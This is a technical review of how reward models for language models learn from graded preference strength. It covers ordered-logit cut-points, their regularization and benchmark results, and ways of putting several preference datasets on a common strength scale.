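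Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extends the Bradley-Terry model to ordered labels for preference strength, with ties as a special case. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, uses a scale of strong, moderate and mild preference in each direction with "no preference" in the middle, the same seven levels as above. His version with logistic error has the same formula, and he notes that it reduces to Bradley-Terry with only two levels. Ordinal comparisons were an established topic by the time Cattelan (2012) reviewed the field in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Afsharrad and colleagues cite none of these three works. Liu and colleagues had also already published their probabilistic framework for ordinal feedback, based on the unbiasedness condition, but it doesn't learn cut-points.

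In Agresti's main example, an experiment from 1958, 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. The fitted cut-points were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so the interval for a moderate preference is 1.57 wide and the one for a mild preference only 0.46. Evenly spaced margins such as 1, 2 and 3 would have misrepresented how these raters used the scale.

He could also test the model, because each pair of ribbons had 30 labels. The model fit well: its misfit statistic was 49.8, and the average for a correct model would be about 53. A different model, which compares each level only with its neighbours, fit about equally well, with a statistic of 48.2, so even this dataset couldn't establish the exact form of the relationship. A preference dataset with one final label per pair doesn't allow this check on individual pairs.

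Agresti warns that the labels weren't independent, because the same 30 people judged every pair. If the model holds, the estimates still approach the right values as data accumulates, but the usual standard errors are wrong. This warning applies to annotators too.

### Symmetric and asymmetric cut-points

In the symmetric version of the model, the cut-points for the two directions mirror each other. For example, if A must lead by 3 to be "much better", B must too. Seven levels have six cut-points, so the symmetric version learns only three numbers, while the asymmetric version learns all six separately.

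A real asymmetry between the cut-points has to come from something that distinguishes the two positions, such as reading order, because which response counts as A is arbitrary. HelpSteer2 has a small imbalance of this kind, since annotators chose the second response somewhat more often. Afsharrad and colleagues instead motivate the asymmetric version by suggesting that annotators may hesitate more over strong praise than over strong criticism. This does not explain an asymmetry, because "A is much better than B" praises A and criticises B at the same time. Symmetric cut-points follow from Agresti's assumption that order has no effect, and Afsharrad and colleagues prove a similar result.

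Each positive cut-point equals the one before it plus the exponential of a learned number. The exponential is always positive, so the cut-points stay in the right order. The cut-points' learning rate is 0.001, much higher than the network's 0.000001.

### Why the cut-points need a penalty

If the reward model places every training pair in the correct interval, it can lower the loss further by multiplying all its scores and cut-points by the same number greater than 1. For a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 and an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the predicted probability of that label is 24.5%. Doubling everything gives a gap of 2 and an interval from 1 to 3, which raises the probability to 46%. Multiplying the original values by 10 raises it to 98.7%. The ranking and the interval predicted for each pair stay the same, but the probability rises because the intervals widen while the random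 error stays the same size. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution minimizes the loss in this situation, much as no finite gap minimizes the ordinary loss when one response always wins.

Agresti didn't need to worry about this because 300 scattered labels couldn't all fit in the right intervals with only five ribbon scores. A large network fits its labels much more closely. After five passes over HelpSteer2, the symmetric model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of its training pairs and was within one level for 95.7%.

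The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss. This limits the cut-points directly and the rewards indirectly, since the loss increases when a "slightly better" pair has a reward gap far above the interval for that label. With λ at 0, the outer cut-points kept growing throughout training. With λ at 0.1 they settled after several sudden jumps, and with λ at 1 they settled early. The researchers excluded checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the periods of rapid change because their rewards were unreliable.

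Useful values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 5 and differed by model and dataset. The method learns the relative positions of the cut-points, but the overall scale of the rewards still depends on λ, which somebody has to choose. This weakens the objection that the older losses need hand-picked settings.

### Penalising every wrong cut-point

Afsharrad and colleagues test a second way of learning cut-points, the all-threshold loss, which they adapt from Rennie and Srebro (2005). It treats each cut-point as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the gap is above it. A label of "A slightly better" means the gap should be above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 1.5 and 3. The loss adds up six logistic penalties, one for each cut-point.

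The all-threshold loss therefore penalizes large mistakes more heavily than the ordered-logit loss. If the judge says B is much better, the gap should be below all six cut-points, but a gap of 1 is above four of them. The ordered-logit loss is then 4.0 with a pull of 0.98, while the all-threshold loss is 9.9 with a pull of 3.8. A single badly mislabelled pair can do correspondingly more damage under the all-threshold loss.

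The published formula for this loss gives "no preference" and "A slightly better" the same interval. That is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, the method's results would understate what it can do.

### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned Mistral model. They trained each one separately on HelpSteer2 and the larger HelpSteer3, and compared three ordinal methods against older losses that use a margin, a weight or soft labels. The table shows the symmetric ordered-logit model's average accuracy next to that of the best older loss in each setting.

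| Training data and model | RewardBench, symmetric | RewardBench, best older loss | RM-Bench, symmetric | RM-Bench, best older loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (weight) | 64.7 | 63.0 (weight) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (weight) |
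| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (weight) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (weight) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

The symmetric model had the highest average of all six methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons (3 on RewardBench and 4 on RM-Bench). An older loss came first in 4, and the all-threshold loss came first in the other.

The symmetric model's advantage is that it was rarely far behind the best older loss. No single older loss did well in every setting, and a developer can't know beforehand which one will suit a given model. Averaged over the six settings, the symmetric model beat each older loss on both benchmarks by 1.0 to 4.7 points, slightly below the published claim of 2–5%. Its average lead over the best older loss in each setting was about 0.2 points.

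The case for symmetry is stronger, since the symmetric model beat the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The asymmetric and all-threshold models had lower average scores than the margin loss on both benchmarks, so learning the cut-points alone isn't enough to improve a reward model.

All these results come from a single random seed, and chance seems to affect the scores considerably. The symmetric Llama model trained on clean HelpSteer2 labels scored 48.7 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons in the main results, but 41.8 as the baseline for a later test. Most leads in the table are smaller than this 6.9-point gap, although averages should vary less than scores for one category.

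The comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so we can't tell from the tables how much any of the six methods gained from the grades. The published list of settings the researchers tried includes several values of λ but no alternative margins, weights or target probabilities, and this difference may have favoured the ordinal methods.

### Predicting the grade

A model with cut-points also predicts a grade, which allows a more direct test than the benchmarks of whether it has learned preference strength.

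In the paper's text, Llama's accuracy on HelpSteer3's validation data is about 55% for the exact level and 85% within one level. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the same method got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one level.

Afsharrad and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 pairs to test whether one could train a reward model with an older loss and then fit cut-points to the gaps between its scores. The table compares their results with a rule that always answers "no preference". The figures for that rule are estimates from the label distribution Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset, in which 22% of pairs have a combined grade of 0 and 33% have a slight preference.

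| Method | Exact level | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no preference" | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Weight, cut-points fitted later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin, cut-points fitted later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, cut-points fitted later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric, cut-points learned together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

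The symmetric model clearly beats the constant answer, so it has learned something about preference strength. But all three older models do worse than a rule that doesn't use the responses, which suggests that their cut-points were fitted badly. The researchers fitted the cut-points to reward gaps on the training pairs, after the models had trained on those pairs five times. These gaps were probably larger, and more often in the right direction, than the gaps on new pairs. The weighted model's accuracy within one level fell from 69.3% on training pairs to 37.1% on test pairs. Fitting the cut-points on held-out data would be a fairer test, so the published result doesn't establish that cut-points must be learned during training.

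The 448 pairs may not be fully held out either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the size of HelpSteer2's preference data as 9,125 pairs, which is the 8,677 training pairs plus these 448. That leaves no pairs for a separate validation set, so the same 448 may also have been used to choose which checkpoint to keep.

### The 87% fall in error size

When a model ranks a RewardBench pair incorrectly, Afsharrad and colleagues measure the error by how far the rejected response's score exceeds the chosen one's. The average error was 3.827 for a Llama model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and 0.501 for the symmetric model, which is 87% lower. The plain model's largest errors were around 20, and the symmetric model had none above about 2.5.

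These are raw reward gaps, not adjusted for the two models' different scales. Dividing every score from the plain model by 7.6 would reduce its average error to about 0.5 without changing any rankings. Only the symmetric model has a penalty that keeps its scale small, and that difference could account for some, perhaps most, of the 87%. A fairer measure would divide each model's average error by its average gap on pairs it ranked correctly.

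The raw sizes do mean something. A Bradley-Terry gap of 3.8 corresponds to odds of about 45 to 1, so a model that is wrong by that much on average is badly overconfident. But a developer can often reduce overconfidence by rescaling the scores after training, which needs no strength labels. In reinforcement learning, rescaling the rewards also has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, a setting that developers choose anyway.

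The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282. This is the only comparison with the plain loss and is hard to reconcile with the main results. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 282 errors would mean 90.6% accuracy, but the same configuration averages 84.3% in the main table. That average weights the four categories equally regardless of size, which probably explains only part of the difference.

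### Shifted and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric Llama model on corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. In one test they moved a share of the labels up or down one level with equal probability. In another they replaced a share with levels drawn at random.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted by one | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted by one | RM-Bench, random |
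|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Shifting every label by one level barely changed the benchmark scores, and the model still predicted the original grades about as well on clean validation data. The researchers attribute this to the cut-points absorbing systematic bias. Cut-points could plausibly absorb a systematic bias, such as an annotator always grading one level too strongly, but this experiment didn't test that because the shifts went in random directions.

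The design also makes the benchmark result less surprising. A one-level shift can turn "A slightly better" into "no preference" or "A better", but never into a preference for B. Every pair that had a winner therefore either kept it or became a tie, and the benchmarks test only which response is preferred. Random replacement reverses many preferences, and accuracy fell steadily with it.

The result may mean that the model is robust, or that the exact grade adds little to ranking accuracy beyond the direction and rough strength of the preference. Training the same ordinal model with only three levels (A preferred, no preference, B preferred) would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments don't include this test.

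### One dataset at a time

These experiments trained each model on HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3 alone, so they didn't test pooled training. HelpSteer3 comes closest to a pooled dataset, because two companies supplied its annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that one company's labels, for general, science and coding prompts, peak near "better" in each direction, while the other's, for multilingual prompts, peak at no preference. It suggests that the companies may have trained annotators to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A single set of cut-points can still be right if the prompts were easier, because the true gaps are then smaller. It can't fit both companies if their annotators used the scale differently, because the same reward gap should then produce different grades from each.

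## Putting several datasets on one strength scale

In pooled training, one reward model learns from several datasets whose strength labels may differ in both unit and meaning. For example, training UltraRM, the 13-billion-parameter reward model that accompanies UltraFeedback, required reconciling such labels.

### UltraRM's mixture

Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on 749,702 pairs from the three familiar sources and OpenAI Summarize, a dataset of human preferences between summaries.

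| Source | Pairs | Share of pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 45.4% | Scores from GPT-4 |
| SHP | 198,556 | 26.5% | Reddit votes |
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | 15.8% | Direction only |
| OpenAI Summarize | 92,858 | 12.4% | Scores from people |

They kept an SHP pair only if one comment scored more than twice as high as the other, and sampled at most five pairs per post. Stanford's documentation recommends both steps. SHP includes up to 50 comments per post, which could produce as many as 1,225 pairs, so without the cap a few busy posts could dominate the data.

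Cui and colleagues trained their reward model with Llama 2's margin loss, using the difference between two responses' annotated scores as the margin. They normalized the margins to values above 0 and up to 1 because mismatched score scales could make training unstable. They gave pairs from sources with only rankings a margin of 0.

Anthropic Helpful pairs have no scores and get a margin of zero, while every scored pair has a positive margin. The loss therefore treats each Anthropic Helpful pair as a weaker preference than the narrowest win in UltraFeedback, even if one response is excellent and the other useless. Capping margins at 1 limits the harm.

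The table gives UltraRM's accuracy at predicting human choices, next to a version trained only on UltraFeedback.

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| SHP | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Average | 66.8 | 71.0 |

Pooling gained 4 to 7 points on the three test sets whose sources were in the mixture. On WebGPT, which neither model trained on, it gained 0.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on data that resembles the test data.

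None of these figures shows whether the normalization helped, because Cui and colleagues report no version of UltraRM without margins or with a different normalization. The versions differ in their training data or in which UltraFeedback scores they use, but all have the same loss. Cui and colleagues also don't give the normalization formula. Their reason for normalizing suggests that they rescaled each dataset separately, but they don't state this or specify whether an SHP margin came from the difference between two comments' scores or from the ratio. The Llama 2 paper also doesn't specify margins for its open-source pairs.

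OpenBMB's *UltraRM* (2023), the model's documentation, describes the mixture as UltraFeedback plus an "equal-size" sample from the other three sources. By the paper's counts, the other three supplied 409,677 pairs, 20% more than UltraFeedback. The documentation also gives the model's reward gaps for two WebGPT pairs, 2.42 and 0.19. A margin between 0 and 1 is large enough to matter on that scale, so the missing formula makes the recipe hard to reproduce.

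Adding datasets doesn't guarantee a better model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 68.9 for a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined, and 69.4 for a model trained on just one of them.

### Four pairs to convert

Suppose a developer wants to pool these four pairs:

- a pair graded "better" on Llama 2's four-grade scale
- two UltraFeedback responses with average scores of 4.50 and 3.75
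- two SHP comments with scores of 40 and 10
- a pair with a recorded winner and nothing else

The table shows how seven ways of handling strength affect them. Several entries depend on facts about the whole source, so for those entries the table uses invented but plausible numbers, given below.

| Method | "Better" | 4.50 and 3.75 | 40 and 10 | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the source's maximum | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.10 | No value |
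| Rank within the source | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.80 | No value |
| Log vote ratio | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | 1.39 | Doesn't apply |
| Fit each source to repeated choices | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Discard strength | One win | One win | One win | One win |
| Filter out weak pairs | Kept | Dropped | Kept | No basis for deciding |
| Regrade with one judge | New grade | New grade | New grade | New grade |

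Dividing by the maximum gives the SHP pair the weakest preference of the three labelled pairs, while ranking gives it the strongest.

### Dividing by the maximum

The simplest way to get every source into the range from 0 to 1 is to divide each strength by the largest in its source. If Llama 2's grades are coded from 0 to 3, "better" is a 2 and becomes 0.67. UltraFeedback averages can differ by at most 4 points, so a difference of 0.75 becomes 0.19. If the largest difference between two SHP scores is 300, a difference of 30 becomes 0.10.

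This assumes that the top of every scale represents the same strength and that equal steps below it represent equal differences. Vote counts easily break the first assumption. If one viral post adds a pair whose scores differ by 15,000, the 40-and-10 pair falls from 0.10 to 0.002, even though people's preference between those two comments hasn't changed. Every other SHP pair shrinks by the same factor of 50, leaving almost no strength information in the dataset.

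Taking logarithms of the votes first, or dividing the votes by their 99th percentile and capping larger values at 1, would limit the viral post's effect on the scale. Neither method ensures that the top of one dataset's scale represents the same preference strength as the top of another's.

### Ranking within each source

Replacing each label by its rank within the source also removes the outlier problem, since a pair containing a viral post can rank only one place above the next pair. Suppose annotators call 15% of pairs "significantly better" and 25% "better". The "better" pairs then lie between the 60th and 85th percentiles, with a midpoint of 0.73. The table also assumes that the UltraFeedback difference is larger than 60% of those in its source and the SHP ratio is larger than 80%.

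The method assumes that quality differences have the same spread in every dataset. If one dataset compares a strong model with a weak one and another compares two drafts from the same model, a pair at the 80th percentile has a large quality difference in the first dataset and a small one in the second, but the method assigns both a strength of 0.80.

Real datasets seem to differ in this way. Shen and colleagues used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) to measure how similar the two responses in each pair are. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes the Anthropic Helpful pairs, had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. Similar responses can still differ in quality, but the result is a reason not to assume equal spreads.

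Ranks also change when a developer filters the data. If requiring SHP ratios above 2 removes the bottom half of the source, the pair at the 80th percentile drops to the 60th, even though its votes and text haven't changed.

*ResponseRank* uses ranks without turning them into numbers that have to match across sources. It sorts pairs into groups, or strata, within which strength labels should be comparable, and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the stronger pairs in each group. For two pairs in a group, with reward gaps Δ₁ for the stronger preference and Δ₂ for the weaker, the probability of the observed ranking is

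[e^(Δ₁) / (e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1)] × [e^(Δ₂) / (e^(Δ₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, the term for an imaginary pair with a gap of 0 that is always ranked last. Including this pair makes the model learn direction as well as strength. With gaps of 2 and 1 in the right order, the probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. A pair alone in its group has probability e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same training run can include the direction-only pair without an invented strength.

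A simulation in *ResponseRank* shows the harm in assuming a common scale. It used response time as the strength signal, on the theory that people answer faster when they have a strong preference. The times in each group were multiplied by a random factor, as if some annotators were slower than others. Ranking within groups needed only 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy that the plain loss, which ignores strength, reached with all of it. Ranking everything in one group did only slightly better than the plain loss. A regression that converted times to reward gaps with one formula for all groups did worse than the plain loss.

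The simulation used a tiny network and synthetic choices, and its groups stood for annotators, not datasets. With real labels from MultiPref, ranking pairs by how many of four annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the plain loss, but this test used a single dataset with one kind of label. Grouping also doesn't fully remove the assumption about spreads. If a source contains only close pairs and its rankings are consistent, the loss keeps pushing their gaps apart.

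### Reading a vote ratio as log-odds

One conversion for votes seems to need no fitting. If we treat the 40-and-10 pair as 50 choices, of which A won 80%, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(40/10), or 1.39.

The logarithm of the score ratio gives the strength gap between two SHP comments only if readers saw both equally often. If they didn't, the logarithm of the exposure ratio has to be added. For example, if one comment scored 40 and the other 10, but only half as many readers saw the first, the gap should be ln 8 (2.08) instead of ln 4 (1.39). SHP doesn't record how many readers saw each comment.

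It also requires votes to be independent, which Reddit's aren't. Even with independent votes and no downvotes, the gap of 1.39 would have a standard error of about 0.37 for scores of 40 and 10, but 1.07 for scores of 8 and 2.

Finally, a reader can upvote both comments, so a vote isn't a choice between them. Suppose 80% of readers upvote A and 20% upvote B, independently. Among readers who upvote exactly one, A wins by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 16 to 1, although the ratio of upvotes is 4 to 1. If only 4% and 1% of readers upvote them, the odds are 4.1 to 1, so the conversion works best when few readers vote.

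### Fitting a slope or cut-points for each source

A developer can also estimate the conversion by asking a new panel of judges which response they prefer in a sample of pairs from each source, then measuring how often their choices match the recorded winner. The table uses hypothetical agreement rates of 75% for "better" pairs, 68% for UltraFeedback differences near 0.75, 70% for SHP ratios near 4, and 65% for direction-only pairs. The corresponding gaps are 1.10, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.62.

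For UltraFeedback, this gives a slope of about 1 unit of reward per point. For SHP, dividing 0.85 by ln 4 gives a slope of 0.61 per unit of log ratio. Using a single slope assumes the relationship is linear, which the panel can check. If it is linear, the panel should pick the higher-scored response about 88% of the time when UltraFeedback scores differ by 2 points. If the panel picks it only 80% of the time, the conversion has to flatten out at larger differences.

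Verbal grades have no natural spacing, so it makes more sense to learn their cut-points. The ordered-logit model extends easily to several sources by giving each source its own cut-points and sharing one reward model across all of them, though Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test this.

The fitted rates can serve as soft labels, with a target of 0.75 for "better". They would have a different effect if converted to margins, because a margin of 1.10, the log-odds of 0.75, doesn't produce a reward gap of 1.10. The rates are also averages, so Liu and colleagues' condition can still fail for individual pairs.

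### When the data can identify a source's slope

Estimating the slopes from the pooled data alone would save the cost of a new panel, but whether this can work depends on what the sources have in common.

Suppose labels in source X are on average twice as strong as in source Y. X's pairs may differ twice as much because its responses came from a wider range of models, in which case the developer should leave the labels alone. Or pairs in both sources may differ by similar amounts, but X's judges use stronger labels for the same difference. The developer should then halve X's labels.

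Strength labels alone don't determine a source's scale. If each label equals the source's slope times the true reward gap, labels of 1 and 2 could come from gaps of 1 and 2 with a slope of 1, or from gaps of 2 and 4 with a slope of 0.5. Any other set of labels likewise fits both a steep scale with small gaps and a shallow scale with large ones.

Having several judges independently choose between the responses in the pair labelled 2 helps distinguish a gap of 2, where the winner should get 88% of choices, from a gap of 4, where it should get 98%. But this works only if judges in both sources make equally large random errors. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that A wins as σ(Δ/q), where Δ is the reward gap and q is the size of the random error. A gap of 4 with q = 2 also gives 88%. Multiplying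 the rewards and q by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so choices identify only the ratio Δ/q.

Equal errors are a strong assumption when datasets have different annotators. When Shen and colleagues flipped some labels, the predicted probabilities of models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 50% faster than with most of the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. Most pooled datasets also have only one label per pair, so there are no repeated choices to use.

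Pairs labeled in both datasets solve the problem. If the same pair has a label of 6 in Y and 2 in X, dividing one label by the other cancels the true gap and shows that Y's slope is three times X's. Because real labels are noisy, a developer would need many such pairs, spread over weak and strong preferences.

Shared prompts without shared responses are not enough, because nothing then links a gap in one source to a gap in the other. However, the sources don't need to share a whole pair if their comparisons form a loop. Suppose X contains A over B and B over C, each labeled 1, and Y contains A over C, labeled 6. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which is 2 on X's scale, so Y's slope is again three times X's.

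Khorasani and colleagues prove a related result about loops for the error size q of a single prompt. In their model, each comparison has the score (Δ − m)/q, where m is a known margin. The scores determine q unless one can assign a number to each response so that every margin is the difference between two of those numbers. Take margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce all three margins, so q could be anything. If the margin for A over C is 3 instead, no such numbers exist. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves

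(−1 − 1 + 3)/q = 1/q,

which gives q.

So only margins that aren't additive can identify the scale. The theorem assumes the comparison scores are known, but real data has only choices and grades. Most prompts in the researchers' own data have just one distinct pair of responses, which can't identify q.

Two datasets can also overlap by sharing annotators. If the same annotators grade pairs from both datasets under the same instructions, the grades are on a common scale even when no prompt appears twice, provided that the annotators apply the same standard across topics, such as cooking and law. HelpSteer3's two companies shared neither prompts nor annotators, so the difference between their grades remains ambiguous.

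Sharing a reward model across datasets creates only a weak form of overlap between them. The model may score similar cooking questions from two datasets in much the same way, but it can often distinguish which dataset a pair came from. SHP's comments are human-written and HH-RLHF's responses are machine-written, and Stanford's documentation calls them "two very different distributions". A model that can distinguish the two can also learn systematically larger score gaps for one of them.

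Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, including its domain, and restrict it to values between 0.5 and 2. They don't claim that the learned q matches the true error size, since it may also reflect task difficulty or mistakes by the models they used to fit it. Their best method won 68% and 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. That method also uses margins and corrects for response length, so the gain can't all be credited to the learned scale.

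Of the two formulas tried, only the second would convert label units. The first, (Δ − m)/q, divides the whole difference between the gap Δ and the margin m. Its gradient is half its maximum when the gap equals m, whatever q is, and the loss becomes less sensitive around that point as q grows. The second, Δ/q − m, divides only the gap, which moves the halfway point to qm. If m and q are both 2, the halfway point is a gap of 2 under the first formula and 4 under the second. A developer whose sources use "better" for differences of different sizes needs the second formula.

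### Discarding strength

If the slopes can't be identified, a developer can avoid them by using only which response won each pair. Each of the four pairs then counts as one win under the plain loss, and the direction-only pair needs no special treatment.

Keeping only the direction of each preference assumes that strength adds little once the direction is known, which may be nearly true in a large dataset. The assumption fails when a source has many near-ties. In SHP, a pair with scores of 3 and 2 can differ by a single vote, but it gets the same loss as a pair with scores of 40 and 10.

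### Filtering out weak pairs

Filtering needs only a threshold for each source. Suppose the developer keeps pairs with the top two grades, UltraFeedback pairs with score differences of at least 1 point, and SHP pairs with ratios above 2. This removes the UltraFeedback pair, while the direction-only pair has no strength label to test. The thresholds still imply a rough equivalence between sources, since they set the weakest preference worth training on in each.

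Stanford's documentation has some evidence for filtering SHP. In an experiment on the cooking forum, one model was trained only on pairs with ratios of at least 2, with at most five pairs per post. It was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 than a model trained on more data. The experiment changed the ratio threshold and the cap on pairs per post together, so the cap could account for part of the gain.

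A reward model can estimate preference strength for datasets that record only which response was preferred. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, compute the absolute reward gap for every training pair, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. They then train a new reward model on those pairs and use it to train a language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the language model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

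| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

The filter beat the full data by 5 to 11 points. Each win rate comes from 512 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points. Reporting the best of several subset sizes inflates the win rates for the filter and random sampling alike, but the filter still beat random sampling in all three models. The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others, so the filter's benefit appeared only in the language models.

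Lin and colleagues justify the filter by comparing the loss for a single label with the average loss over many labels. For a pair that A wins with probability p, the two differ by (1−p)Δ, where Δ is the gap. Their formula for the average squared error multiplies the average of (1−p)² by the average of Δ², which is valid only if agreement and gap are unrelated. But they estimate p as σ(Δ), so agreement depends on the gap. The squared error for one pair is 0 at a gap of 0, about 0.08 near a gap of 1.3, and 0.02 at a gap of 3, so it gives no reason to drop the closest pairs. A better reason is that a single label's pull differs from the average pull by 1−p, which is 0.50 for an evenly split pair and 0.05 when the gap is 3.

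Because the filter uses the absolute gap, it also keeps pairs where the initial model scores the labelled loser much higher than the labelled winner. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4's choices matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time, so the filter probably keeps a fair number of doubtful labels.

The experiments don't test pooling, because all the reward-model data came from HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues kept the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant while filtering, and a developer with several sources would need to do something similar. Otherwise, a single threshold on the model's gaps would favour whichever source the initial model separated most widely.

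### Regrading everything with one judge

The most direct way to get a common scale is to ignore the old strength labels and have one judge grade every pair, as INF-ORM's developers did with GPT-4o. This provides the shared judge needed for identification and gives the direction-only pair a strength grade. The new grades for the four pairs depend on the texts, so the old labels aren't enough to calculate them.

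Using a judge to grade every dataset assumes that it applies one standard to all the prompts and that this standard matches the developer's values. A judge biased towards long answers will have that bias in every source, so pooling more data won't average it out. On specialist questions, the judge may lack knowledge that the original annotators had. It may also give its strongest grades to pairs where it ranks the labelled loser higher, and the developer then has to decide whether to trust the judge or the label. Asking the judge which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues do, removes the need for consistent grades but not these other risks.

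### How weights change each source's share

Weighting pairs by preference strength changes how much each pair contributes within its source and, when datasets are pooled, also changes how much each source contributes to training.

At the start of training, reward gaps are near 0 and the plain loss pulls equally on every pair, so a source's share of the total pull equals its share of the pairs. A weight multiplies the pull, while a margin m changes it less, from 0.50 to σ(m). The table applies both to UltraRM's pair counts, assuming that every pair has its source's average normalized strength and that these averages are 0.25 for UltraFeedback, 0.05 for SHP and 0.50 for OpenAI Summarize.

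| Source | Plain loss | Strength as margin | Strength as weight, direction-only pairs weigh 1 | Strength as weight, direction-only pairs weigh 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 45% | 47% | 33% | 60% |
| SHP | 26% | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| OpenAI Summarize | 12% | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 16% | 14% | 46% | 0% |

Using the same strengths as margins barely changes the mixture at the start of training, while using them as weights nearly removes SHP. The default for pairs with no strength matters even more. Anthropic Helpful supplies almost half of the total pull if its pairs get a weight of 1 and none if they get 0.

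Soft labels can also misrepresent the strength of a direction-only pair, which records only which response is preferred. When the two rewards are equal, a "better" pair with a target of 0.75 has a gradient of magnitude 0.25 with respect to the reward gap. A direction-only pair left at its ordinary target of 1 has a gradient of magnitude 0.50, and no finite gap minimizes its loss. The pair with the least information about strength is therefore treated as the strongest preference in the pool. Under the margin loss, the usual default margin of 0 makes it the weakest.

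Dividing each pair's weight by the average weight in its dataset restores each dataset's original share of the total weight. Stronger pairs still count for more within each dataset, and the developer can choose the mix of datasets separately.

### Learning weights from a target dataset

A developer can learn the weights from their effect on the finished model instead of choosing them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small, carefully labelled target dataset and a large mixed one. They train a reward model on the mixed data, calculate how the loss on the target data would change if each training pair weighed slightly more or less, and adjust the weights accordingly. They repeat this many times with a 500-million-parameter model.

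The main training data was 155,577 human preferences from Arena, where users compare answers from different language models. The target was preferences about science, mathematics and coding. Without weights, the loss on unseen target pairs was 0.663, not much better than the 0.693 of a model that gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. In a separate comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that selects pairs and discards the rest. When they discarded a lot of data, some selection methods kept mostly pairs that favoured long answers, which is a risk for any filter that discards so much.

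In another test relevant to regrading, they had Gemini 3 Flash label Arena pairs and compared 110,000 of its labels with 45,000 human ones. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss, but with learned weights, combining the two sets did best. In this case, labels from a single model couldn't replace human ones, but they were useful once training could give the bad ones less weight.

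Learning a separate weight for every pair doesn't scale well, so Driss and colleagues also learned a formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its prompt and responses. The formula improved models of up to 7 billion parameters and also worked on pairs outside its own training data.

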